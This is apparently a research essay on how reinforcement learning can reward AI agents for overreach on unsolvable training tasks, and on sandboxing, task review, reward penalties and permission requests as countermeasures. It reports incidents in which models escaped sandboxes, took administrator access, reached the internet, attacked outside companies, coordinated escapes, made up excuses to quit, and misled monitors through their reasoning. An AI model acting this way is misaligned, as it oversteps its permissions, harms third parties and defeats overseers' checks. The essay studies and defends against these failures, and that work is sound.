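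The prompt then affects whether the tendency shows. In a small example from *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

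After fine-tuning, the two models were about equally able to find exploits but not equally inclined to. Most of Qwen's exploiting depended on the prompt, while much less of GPT-OSS's did. EleutherAI speculates that this difference is related to how slowly Qwen had learned to hack in reinforcement-learning environments, so a model's sensitivity to the prompt may itself depend on how it responds to training.

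Training and the prompt interact, so it is a mistake to ask what percentage of overreach comes from each. Suppose that, with a weak prompt, an agent escapes in 40% of impossible tasks after flawed training and in 2% after clean training, and that a strict prompt reduces these rates to 0.4% and zero. For the agent with flawed training and a weak prompt, clean training alone would prevent 95% of escapes, and a strict prompt alone would prevent 99%. These shares add up to 194% because most of the escapes needed both the flawed training and the weak prompt.

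In this example, a developer that tested the agent only with the strict prompt would see a rate of 0.4% and might conclude that the agent's training had been fine. But the model would still have the tendency when someone ran it with a plainer prompt. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when the models ran on ExploitGym without the system prompts and automatic reviews that the company uses in its products.

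OpenAI's hundredfold drop in overreach might be partly due to the product prompt being unfamiliar. Training strengthens an action in the context where it occurred, so if that context was usually a short research prompt, a long product prompt could weaken the habit simply by looking different. A third condition could test this, using a prompt of the same length and style that doesn't mention limits. If overreach fell nearly as far with that prompt, the instructions to stay within bounds would explain less of the drop, and the habit might return once reinforcement learning also used the product prompt.

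## Restricting access and removing unsolvable tasks

However much overreach comes from reinforcement learning, developers can avoid rewarding it by building sandboxes where it doesn't work and removing tasks that can't be completed without it. The two measures depend heavily on each other.

### What a barrier teaches

Under the principle of least privilege, a process has only the access its current task needs. In a training sandbox built this way, attempts to gain more access fail and so earn no reward. Real barriers sometimes let an attempt succeed, however, so it matters how often this can happen before training starts to reward agents for trying.

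Suppose the permitted route completes a task with probability q. If the agent tries a barrier, the barrier gives way with probability b, and the agent then completes the task. If the barrier holds, the agent returns to the permitted route, but the turns it has lost lower its chances by c. Trying the barrier changes the expected reward by:

gain from trying = b + (1 − b)(q − c) − q = b(1 − q + c) − c

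If the barrier always holds, the gain is −c, so training mildly discourages attempts. If q is 60% and c is five percentage points, the gain is positive only when the barrier fails more than about 11% of the time, and even a mediocre sandbox should fail less often than that.

On an unsolvable task, q is zero. The agent has no chance of success to lose, so c is also zero and the gain is b. Trying to get past the barrier therefore increases expected reward, even if it rarely works. If it never works, every rollout fails and training doesn't change how often the agent tries. So a flawed sandbox can still discourage overreach on solvable tasks, but any flaw rewards it on unsolvable ones.

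Modern training involves so many rollouts that even rare failures add up. If agents tried to get past a barrier in 1% of three million rollouts and succeeded once in every thousand tries, they would get through 30 times.

### Building a restricted sandbox

Giving each rollout its own short-lived credentials limits what an agent can do and lets investigators trace an action to the rollout that took it. OpenAI's agents instead shared one set of credentials for the package service, and later used them as a starting point for gaining administrator rights there.

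The agents' message board depended on those shared credentials and on a service that many sandboxes could write to. Once agents share what they find, b is no longer fixed by the barrier, because one agent's discovery improves the odds for all the others. A read-only copy of the packages inside each sandbox would remove this channel. Making a shared service read-only may not be enough if the service can still fetch things from elsewhere, because an agent may use it to reach the internet, as OpenAI's agents did.

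A narrow network allows connections only to a few approved destinations. The controls belong outside the sandbox, where an agent that gains root can't change them. OpenAI's plan calls for two separate layers, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. If each layer failed 1% of the time and the failures were independent, both would fail at the same time only 0.01% of the time. A single wrong setting that affected both layers would remove most of that benefit.

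A full reset has to cover everything a rollout could write to, including outside services. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package service. That access outlasted individual sandboxes, and agents kept using it until 4 July.

OpenAI's first repairs fixed only some of these problems. On 5 and 6 July it removed the shared credentials from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the package service and limited the requests agents could make. These repairs held for about two days. OpenAI removed the service from its research sandboxes only after the attack on Hugging Face.

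Restricting access can also break tasks, as it did with OpenAI's spreadsheet task. A developer that tightens its sandboxes without rechecking its tasks lowers b, but may also create more tasks where any b above zero is enough to reward overreach.

### Whether restriction teaches restraint

The main objection to relying on barriers is that an agent gets no practice in leaving forbidden access alone if it never encounters any it could use. It may even learn that it is allowed to use whatever it can reach, which is true in a perfectly restricted sandbox but not outside it. Claude Opus 4.7 made roughly this mistake when it attacked a real company. Anthropic says the model assumed the company was in scope partly because the company was reachable from the exercise network. There is no evidence that restricted training caused the mistake, but such training would do little to correct it.

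OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain. In deployment, OpenAI gives models broader access and relies more on their alignment and on other controls. This makes the objection more pressing, because an agent trained only behind barriers would get this broader access with little practice in using it.

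*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), argues that every escape attempt is an alignment failure, even if software blocks it. This seems right, since a blocked model doesn't get the reward but may still be inclined to try. In a few replays of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic let its coding product's permission checks block the models' actions. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. A developer that counts only successful escapes would miss this difference.

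The alternative to restricting access is to leave forbidden access available and score the agent on whether it uses it. For example, a sandbox might contain the password to a forbidden folder, with invented contents so that opening it harms nobody. Training would then include some rollouts in which overreach was possible and restraint scored better. But this depends on detecting when the agent uses the password. A monitor that misses one use in ten rewards overreach much as a restriction that fails one time in ten does, and agents may use available access far more often than they get past a restriction.

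Agents might also learn to recognise the trap without becoming more careful elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like those in a test can reduce misbehaviour on that test without carrying over well to different situations. They report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on a test in which Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. All four of Anthropic's hacking incidents involved models newer than Haiku 4.5, so a model that resists one temptation evidently may not resist another.

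*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* comes close to comparing the two approaches. According to thezvi's summary in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, preventing the model from hacking its coding tasks reduced misbehaviour elsewhere, and so did making its safety training more varied. Safety training that used only chat-like prompts produced good behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. These results support both closing loopholes and teaching restraint, provided the teaching happens in settings like those where agents work. They may not apply to access, however, because the loopholes studied were ways to cheat on coding tasks.

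Some of Anthropic's alignment environments train restraint more directly by deliberately blocking a task and rewarding the agent only if it accepts failure. An unsolvable task is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when the verifier rewards only a result that requires overreach.

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it left these tasks out of the version it released. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazier, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake and no longer thinks the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness. Anthropic's later retraining experiment is encouraging, but it tested the effect of adding practice in restraint and did not compare practice with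 barriers.

A direct test would start four training runs from one checkpoint. Two runs would use tight sandboxes and two would use loose ones, and one run of each kind would include tasks that score the use of forbidden access. All four models would then get new tasks with unfamiliar kinds of access within reach. If restriction alone is enough, the two models trained in tight sandboxes should do about equally well.

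### How tasks become unsolvable

Anthropic says that training environments where agents can cheat, or must cheat to finish, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The calculation above suggests that unsolvable tasks deserve particular attention, because an agent has nothing to lose by trying to get past a barrier in them.

Few of these unsolvable tasks look strange to their designers. OpenAI's examples involved unreachable links, a missing file and an interface without the needed function. In each case, a designer could write a sensible instruction and a working verifier without noticing that the agent had no way to complete the task.

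A task that passed inspection when it was created can also become unsolvable later, because a web page moves, a package disappears from a server, or a service fails for an hour while thousands of rollouts are running. Generating tasks automatically adds to the problem, because one faulty template can produce hundreds of tasks with the same missing file.

### Finding unsolvable tasks

The most direct way to check that a task is solvable is to run a reference solution. If it earns full reward, the verifier accepts at least one answer, but an agent in the sandbox may still be unable to produce that answer. Amazon's stored patches have this weakness, and office tasks have a similar one. A reference script for the timestamp task could have passed by setting the time directly in the site's database, which no agent could do through the interface. A better reference would be a complete rollout in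 the agent's own sandbox, with the agent's tools and permissions, though this takes more work and has to be repeated whenever the sandbox changes.

Repeated failure by strong models is easier to detect, but it doesn't show whether a task is impossible or just hard. If a model fails a task 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 5%. Developers want to keep hard but solvable tasks, because a model has the most to learn from problems it can only just solve.

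Treating any success as proof that a task works is a more dangerous error, because a task that agents solve only by overreaching then looks solvable. *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes a small experiment in which four frontier models often hacked the tests of an impossible sorting task, sometimes despite an explicit prohibition. A developer that used those models to screen the task might have kept it. The supposedly impossible ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models have solved may be a larger example. The filter works best with a capable model that doesn't overreach, but the developer is still trying to train such a model.

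Reviewing suspicious successes can catch some of these cases. Reviewers might start with tasks that only one rollout solved, because the group-relative rule reinforces overreach most strongly there. This works only while overreach is rare, because once half the rollouts on a broken task overreach, their successes look like ordinary progress.

The volume of rollouts makes review hard as well. Suppose one success in a thousand involves overreach, and an automatic reviewer catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other successes. Only about one flag in 12 will be correct. People who see that many false alarms may begin to dismiss real ones. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

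An agent's reasoning can also mislead an automatic reviewer. When Anthropic ran a monitor over the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Reviewers therefore need to assess an agent's actions separately from its explanations.

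If reviewers suspect that a task depends on overreach, they can block that access and rerun the task. If the model no longer succeeds, the task probably had no permitted solution, or at least none the model could find.

Developers could also let agents report tasks as impossible. Many reports about the same task would suggest that it is unsolvable, but a single report may be an excuse. Anthropic flagged biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training and classed 18.6% of it as manufactured excuses to give up.

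EleutherAI proposes testing another kind of warning, called a canary, which is an easily hackable problem placed in an evaluation set. If a model starts exploiting canaries, something in training may have taught it to hack. This might prompt a developer to look for a faulty task, though the canary won't identify which one. EleutherAI also asks how far removing only the easy opportunities suppresses hacking. This matters because any review will find the obvious faults first, and the ones that remain may reward more elaborate overreach.

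### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic was repairing environments well before it discovered its incidents. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after they were fixed. That figure doesn't separate unsolvable tasks from other problems.

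After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. For evaluations, it built a classifier that detects aggressive probing or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the task ends, an agent whose attempt fails loses its whole chance of success instead of a few turns. In the earlier example, trying the barrier would improve the agent's chance of success only if more than 60% of attempts got through. Ending an unsolvable task would not deter the agent, because it has no chance of success to lose.

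If training used the same classifier, and every blocked attempt scored zero while every unnoticed one kept its reward, training would favour attempts that the classifier misses. Anthropic says it modified the version used in training to avoid this incentive. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer classifier.

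Anthropic now also asks outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. The evaluators should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. If the barrier fails, a model told it has no access may doubt that the internet it sees is real, while an instruction not to use the internet still applies.

OpenAI's early changes were mostly to containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company strengthened and tested its research environments during a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays in place even when no one needs it. The plan in OpenAI's technical report, published later in August, covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident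 response in some detail but doesn't include a check that training tasks are solvable, which is surprising because broken tasks feature prominently in the same report.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include using both AI agents and manual review to clean up training datasets, which could catch unsolvable tasks. They also recommend testing every service a model could touch during training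 by attacking it.

OpenAI went further in October by describing an "offline world" for training, and in November it said that frontier training should have no live internet access. This should make it harder for agents to find answers or outside systems. Any task that relies on a live page will then need a stored copy or have to be removed.

### Measured effects

Most of the measurements so far concern containment and detection. The September breach, in which a model in training reached the internet, is a discouraging result for containment because it came after the pause and the first round of hardening. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it, so detection worked even though containment had failed. The tests that OpenAI described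 in October also found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The tests are meant to find such gaps, but the gaps suggest that b was still above zero.

Monitoring looks better. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already knew about, which is easier than catching a new kind of escape.

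None of this measures whether the repairs changed what agents learn. The closest evidence comes from the variant of Opus 4.8 that attacked a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic trained it on 80 real environments that either a model had hacked during a training run or reviewers had found to be hackable. The experiment shows that the kinds of flaws developers actually produce can do serious damage when flawed environments are concentrated in training. It is still unknown what effect these flaws have at their usual frequency, or how much of the damage comes from unsolvable tasks rather than from working tasks with a loophole.

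If Anthropic still has the original versions of the environments it repaired in April, it could test whether the repairs affect how often a model tries to leave a sandbox when it gets stuck. It could train two copies of one checkpoint, one on the original environments and one on the repaired ones, each mixed with working tasks in the usual proportion, and compare the two models' behavior.

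## Penalising excess access and rewarding requests for permission

Barriers and repairs leave gaps, so developers can also change the scoring. They can penalise an agent for overstepping, or reward it for asking permission and for reporting that a task can't be done. Neither works quite as one might expect, because the group-relative rule is often unaffected by the size of a reward difference.

### What a charge teaches

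Take the eight attempts again, with the overreaching rollout as the only success, and subtract a charge c from its reward. It now scores 1 − c and the other seven score 0, so the group mean is (1 − c)/8. For ordinary rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick give the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G, which is √7/8 for one success in eight. The charge shrinks it by the same factor of 1 − c. For any c below 1:

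advantage = (7/8)(1 − c) ÷ (√7/8)(1 − c) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The penalty c cancels out, so training reinforces an overreach that loses 90% of its reward exactly as strongly as one that loses nothing. The overreach's advantage changes sign only when c exceeds 1, the full reward for the task. It then becomes −2.65, and each of the seven honest failures gets +0.38.

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so with a penalty of c the overreaching rollout's advantage is 7/8 × (1 − c). A penalty of 0.2 lowers this from 0.875 to 0.70, so training still reinforces overreaching, but less strongly.

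A small penalty works much better on a task that the agent can finish within its scope. If the other seven rollouts all succeed without overreaching, the overreaching rollout is the only one below full reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives it an advantage of −2.65, even if the penalty is tiny.

| Charge | Only success, with division | Only success, without division | All eight succeed, with division | All eight succeed, without division |
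|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | +0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +2.65 | +0.70 | −2.65 | −0.18 |
| 0.9 | +2.65 | +0.09 | −2.65 | −0.79 |
| 1.5 | −2.65 | −0.44 | −2.65 | −1.31 |

With the division, a small penalty is very effective when the agent doesn't need to overstep but useless when it does. A developer who tried a penalty of 0.2 on working tasks might see overreach disappear and wrongly conclude that the penalty was large enough.

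*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes both this division and GRPO's division of each rollout's contribution by its length. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a long failure over more tokens, so an agent that probes its sandbox for 40 turns and fails is penalised less per token than one that makes an honest attempt and fails in five.

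Dropping the division is also risky when a reward has several parts, as it does once a developer adds a penalty. In a tool-calling experiment in *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained with the division wrote its calls in the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, it never used the correct format, though it chose its calls nearly as accurately. GDPO's method standardises each part of the reward separately and then adds the results. If success and the penalty had equal weight, the lone overreaching success would get +2.65 for succeeding and −2.65 for overreaching, and a slightly heavier penalty would make training discourage it. These figures are calculated rather than measured, since the experiment tested formatting rather than access.

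### Six kinds of authority

The most detailed attempt to train with such a charge is by Tu and Tu, published in August 2026. A program they call a broker, which the agent can't see, scores every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions of authority:

- changing the state of the system
- running code
- reaching the edge of the environment or going beyond it
- reading sensitive data
- affecting more than the task's target
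- leaving changes that outlast the task

The broker scores each action before it runs, based on the command, and again afterwards, based on its effects, such as changed files. It keeps the higher score on each dimension, so a blocked attempt still counts. The rollout's score on each dimension is the highest that any of its actions received.

The penalty applies only to authority above the task's "sufficient-authority envelope", which sets a level for each dimension. The broker records the highest level reached, so reading one password file is recorded much the same as reading fifty, although the penalty also includes a capped amount for excess at individual steps.

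The reward has eight terms:

| What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Completing the task | +0.60 |
| Gathering enough evidence before answering | +0.20 |
| Correctly passing the task to a human | +0.10 |
| Excess authority | −0.20 |
| Using many actions or repeating them | −0.05 |
| Severity of actions the broker blocked | −0.75 |
| Malformed or unsupported actions | −0.05 |
| Forbidden reads | −0.12 |

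Tu and Tu used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 1,500 tasks, with eight rollouts each. The tasks include finding information in files, fixing code and moving data between services. More than a third test restraint, for instance by leaving a secret where the agent will come across it.

The original and trained models then each produced 2,896 rollouts on 500 new tasks. "Safe success" means completing the task with enough evidence, no forbidden changes and no excess authority. The rate of safe success rose from 64.36% for the original model to 98.48% for the trained one, while the share of rollouts that succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

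Most of the rise in safe success comes from the model completing more tasks. Judging by the counts, the original model completed about 69% of the tasks, with or without excess authority, and the trained one 99%. Less overreach can account for at most about four points of the 34-point rise. Still, successes with excess authority fell from 132 to 23 while total successes rose by almost half, so the agent can't have reduced its overreach by doing less.

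These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, the runs reached 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% safe success, against 61.7% for the original model. Tu and Tu chose the 97.6% run before running the full evaluation, but they had drawn the 206 tasks from that evaluation's 500, so the choice wasn't independent of the final test. The weaker runs sometimes produced malformed commands on unfamiliar services. A developer who trained only once should expect a result closer to 86%.

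Tu and Tu also built the tasks themselves, largely with AI coding tools, from a limited number of templates. The trained agent succeeded safely in all 1,020 rollouts on task families it had never seen, which suggests that the new families weren't very different or very hard. About 98% of the improvement on the smaller set had appeared a third of the way through training, which Tu and Tu take as a sign that the tasks lacked variety.

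### Whether these weights would stop overreach on a broken task

The reward works well when a designer deliberately makes a task impossible and expects the agent to hand it over to a human. Assuming a correct handover counts as completing the task, it earns 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.90.

An accidentally unsolvable task is different because its verifier still checks for the impossible result. An agent that gathers evidence and stops can earn about 0.20. One that completes the task by overreaching gains 0.60 for success and loses 0.20 × P, where P is the measure of excess authority. The penalty outweighs the gain only if P exceeds 3. Tu and Tu don't give a range for P. If P can't exceed 1, successful overreach comes out 0.40 ahead, or 0.28 if it also involves a forbidden read. With the 0.40 lead, the only success among eight attempts would get an advantage of +0.35 under Dr. GRPO, compared with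 +0.53 without the penalty.

By this calculation, the charge for excess authority would not make successful overreach unprofitable. The larger charge for blocked actions does more. Suppose overreach succeeds with probability p, the broker blocks every other attempt at full severity, and P is 1 either way. Then:

gain from trying = 0.60p − 0.20 − 0.75(1 − p) = 1.35p − 0.95

Trying to escape raises the agent's expected reward only if it succeeds more than about 70% of the time. Without the penalties, any chance of success would raise it. The penalties depend on the broker recognising the attempt, so an agent that escapes through an unanticipated flaw may avoid both.

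A developer could make the penalty for excess authority larger than the reward for success, but somebody has to judge how much authority each task needs, and some of those judgements will be wrong. If the limit for a task is too low, a penalty that large teaches the agent to fail the task rather than use the authority it requires. Tu and Tu set their weights by hand and did not test substantially different ones.

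### Choosing the weaker tool

ToolPrivBench, a narrower benchmark introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), provides three standard tools and three more powerful ones for every task, and any of the six can complete it. The standard tools fail the first time with a temporary error unrelated to permissions. An agent counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool while a standard one remains untried.

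Six of the eleven models tested did this in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios. Failure made it more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to one after trying a single standard tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

Yang and colleagues first trained models to imitate 1,994 careful transcripts from a larger model. They then used GRPO on 1,199 other tasks, with eight attempts each and this reward:

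| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished with standard tools only | 1 |
| Tried every standard tool before turning to a powerful one | 0.3 |
| Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

The reward also includes a small adjustment for length and efficiency. Premature escalation scores two points lower than finishing properly. That gap is twice the full reward for the task, so it is large enough that training discourages early escalation instead of reinforcing it. An agent that escalates early while the other seven attempts fail gets −2.65, even though it finished the task.

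The reward is much more lenient towards late escalation. An agent that has tried every standard tool earns 0.3 for switching to a powerful one and 0.1 for stopping. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, this small difference gives a lone late escalation an advantage of +2.65. This leniency is reasonable in ToolPrivBench, because the agent has permission to use all six tools. If the powerful tools were out of scope, the same reward would teach agents to overreach as a last resort, which is roughly what happened in many of the reported incidents.

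The training tasks also contain no dead ends. A standard tool that fails once works on the second call, so retrying always works. By contrast, OpenAI's agent with the unreachable spreadsheet links could have retried indefinitely without success.

Within these limits, the method reduced over-privileged choices by Qwen3-8B from 64.9% of scenarios to 27.0%, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Yang and colleagues tried to train only one model without the imitation stage, and its reward collapsed to almost nothing, so the stage seems to have been necessary, at least for that model. One ordinary safety-training method, which taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, instead raised its over-privileged choices from 50.4% to 60.7%.

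ToolPrivBench is also a useful outside test of Tu and Tu's agent. The agent made over-privileged choices in 45.0% of scenarios, against 45.2% for the untrained model, so its restraint did not carry over. When the prompt asked for the least privilege, the rates were 37.9% for the agent and 41.2% for the untrained model. Tu and Tu then trained the agent on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's, and its rate fell to 38.1% without that prompt and 26.7% with it. On the narrow-habit view, overreach is tied to the context in which it was trained, and restraint seems to be tied to its training context about as closely.

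Telling an agent how powerful its tools are may achieve some of this without training. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) added each tool's privilege level to its description and ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege at best raised the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. A developer can only label tools it knows the agent has, so labels would not have helped with a browser that nobody realised was running as root.

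### Paying for an honest report

An agent with an impossible task needs a better option than overreaching, such as an action that ends the task and reports that it can't be done. The action has to work, unlike the command that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times, and it has to earn more reward than failing the task does.

Suppose reporting earns a reward of *a*, while overreach earns 1 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Overreach then has the higher expected reward when *p* > *a*. In a sandbox where overreach succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a reward of 0.05 for reporting is more than enough. On OpenAI's timestamp task, where root access was easy to get, *p* was probably close to 1, so the reward for reporting would have had to be nearly as large as the reward for success. Rewarding reports therefore works best alongside barriers that usually prevent overreach.

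A high reward a for reporting a task as impossible encourages the agent to give up on tasks that are hard but solvable. If the permitted route works with probability q and nobody checks reports, the agent earns more on average by reporting whenever a > q. For example, if a is 0.3, an agent that could solve a task one time in five does better to call it impossible.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Suppose seven of eight rollouts report failure and the eighth makes an honest attempt. The attempt gets +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, for any a between 0 and 1. Training therefore discourages honest attempts that succeed less than half the time, even if a report earns only 0.05. It also discourages rare overreaches that succeed less than half the time, which is a small benefit. Once all eight rollouts report failure, they have equal rewards and training no longer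 corrects them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several earlier projects ran into an "abstention trap" or vanishing training signals of this kind.

Experiments on simple questions show how hard it is to set a penalty at the right level. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model answered school mathematics problems and scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty was well below the break-even level, at which answering scores no better on average than abstaining, the model kept answering nearly everything, including most of the problems on which it should have abstained. At four times the break-even level, it said "I don't know" even to problems it had always solved before. At 1.25 times, it was more selective but still abstained on only 11% of the problems it had found difficult. *Knowing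 When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for giving up simply as a way to control how often a model gives up.

Other methods adjust the reward to the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR* (2026), a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the reward for abstaining falls from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. This makes sense for mathematics, but it could backfire on a broken agent task, because the method would count successful overreach as a correct answer. As overreach became more common, the incentive meant to prevent it would weaken. An honest report would earn 0.75 if one attempt in eight overreached, 0 if half did, and nearly −1 if almost all did.

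*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates the chance of success before this training begins and sets the basic reward for abstaining at one minus that estimate. Overreach that develops later can't lower that part of the reward. But the method also applies a penalty when a batch contains more refusals than expected. If a web service failed and broke a hundred tasks, honest reports would become more common and the penalty would discourage them.

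A developer could avoid most of this by checking each report and rewarding only the true ones. Checking is easy when the designer has blocked the task on purpose. But when a task is broken by accident, the designer believes a solution exists, so an automatic check would mark an honest report as false. The developer could withhold the reward until someone had looked at the task, or leave disputed rollouts out of training. Both options would take extra time, but they would avoid punishing the agent for correctly reporting a fault the designer had missed.

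*Bench2Robust* (2026) trains tool-using agents to recover from failures. Some of its episodes can't pass the verifier, but its reward has no positive term for stopping correctly. The paper doesn't claim that its agents learned from the reward when to stop, since they had separate rules to stop after exhausting the available routes.

### Asking before acting

A request for permission can leave the task alive, which a report of failure doesn't. It also costs somebody's attention, so a reward has to discourage needless requests without suppressing the necessary ones. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, uses a reward with this structure. A correct decision not to ask earns 1, a necessary question earns 1 minus the cost of asking, an unnecessary question loses that cost, and failing to ask when it was necessary loses 1. If n is the probability that a question is necessary and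 k is the cost of asking:

expected reward for asking = n − k

expected reward for not asking = 1 − 2n

Asking is better when n, the probability that the robot needs to ask, is greater than (1 + k)/3. If k is 0.2, the robot should ask when that probability is above 40%. For an action that could damage someone else's system, a designer would want a much lower threshold and could get one by increasing the loss for failing to ask.

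Agents can learn to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave agents software and database tasks with obstacles that they couldn't resolve alone. During training, it scored each question and added a reward for the share of obstacles the agent found. On new tasks, a larger share of the agents' questions were useful, and the agents found more of the obstacles and completed more tasks. *HiL-Bench* reports that the skill carried over between the two kinds of task.

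These results are encouraging, but asking for information is different from asking for permission. Asking which of two files to edit makes an agent more likely to succeed, so even an outcome reward encourages the question. But an agent that asks whether it may use an administrator account gains nothing over one that just uses it, and risks a refusal. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards questions according to how much the agent learns from the answer about the correct response. By that measure, a routine "yes" to a permission request might be worth almost nothing, even though the agent needed it.

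Permission therefore needs a charge for acting without it. Suppose the action would complete the task, a person refuses with probability r, and accepting a refusal earns a. Asking then has an expected reward of (1 − r) + ra − k, while acting without permission earns 1 − c. Asking is better when:

c > r(1 − a) + k

If half of all requests are refused, a is 0.3 and k is 0.05, the charge only has to exceed 0.40. When honest failure was the only alternative, it had to exceed the full reward for the task. Restraint can therefore be taught with a much smaller charge when requests are sometimes approved, at least in terms of expected reward.

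Training also needs a person, or more likely a program, to answer the agent's requests. If the program always agreed, the agent would learn to treat asking as a formality and would get no practice in accepting a refusal. An agent that never asks may first need to learn to ask by imitation, because CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, can reward only questions that appear in a rollout.

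### When people approve almost everything

In deployment, a request protects people only if somebody reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't bad in itself. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they evidently object when they are paying attention to a larger decision.

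Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. That less easily explains the decline over a session, which is a strong argument against training agents to ask about everything.

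Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether the user has authorised an action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. When an action is blocked, the agent can look for a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier does less well on actions that look like honest problem-solving. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it treated a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. Tu and Tu cite an outside test that found a miss rate as high as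 81%. More than a third of the actions in that test never reached the classifier. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and companies' products and outside tests change quickly, so these rates may not hold.

Training should probably teach agents to ask seldom and clearly. A person can judge a request if the agent names the account it wants to use and explains why the permitted route failed, but not if the request is just one more prompt in a series of 60.

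### Penalties from a model

A language model can read a rollout and recognise kinds of overreach that a broker like Tu and Tu's would miss because its designers didn't think to measure them. OpenAI plans to use what it calls alignment reward models throughout reinforcement learning to discourage unsafe behaviour. It also plans to make these reward models more sensitive and consistent, and to train its models to be more honest about their actions and failures.

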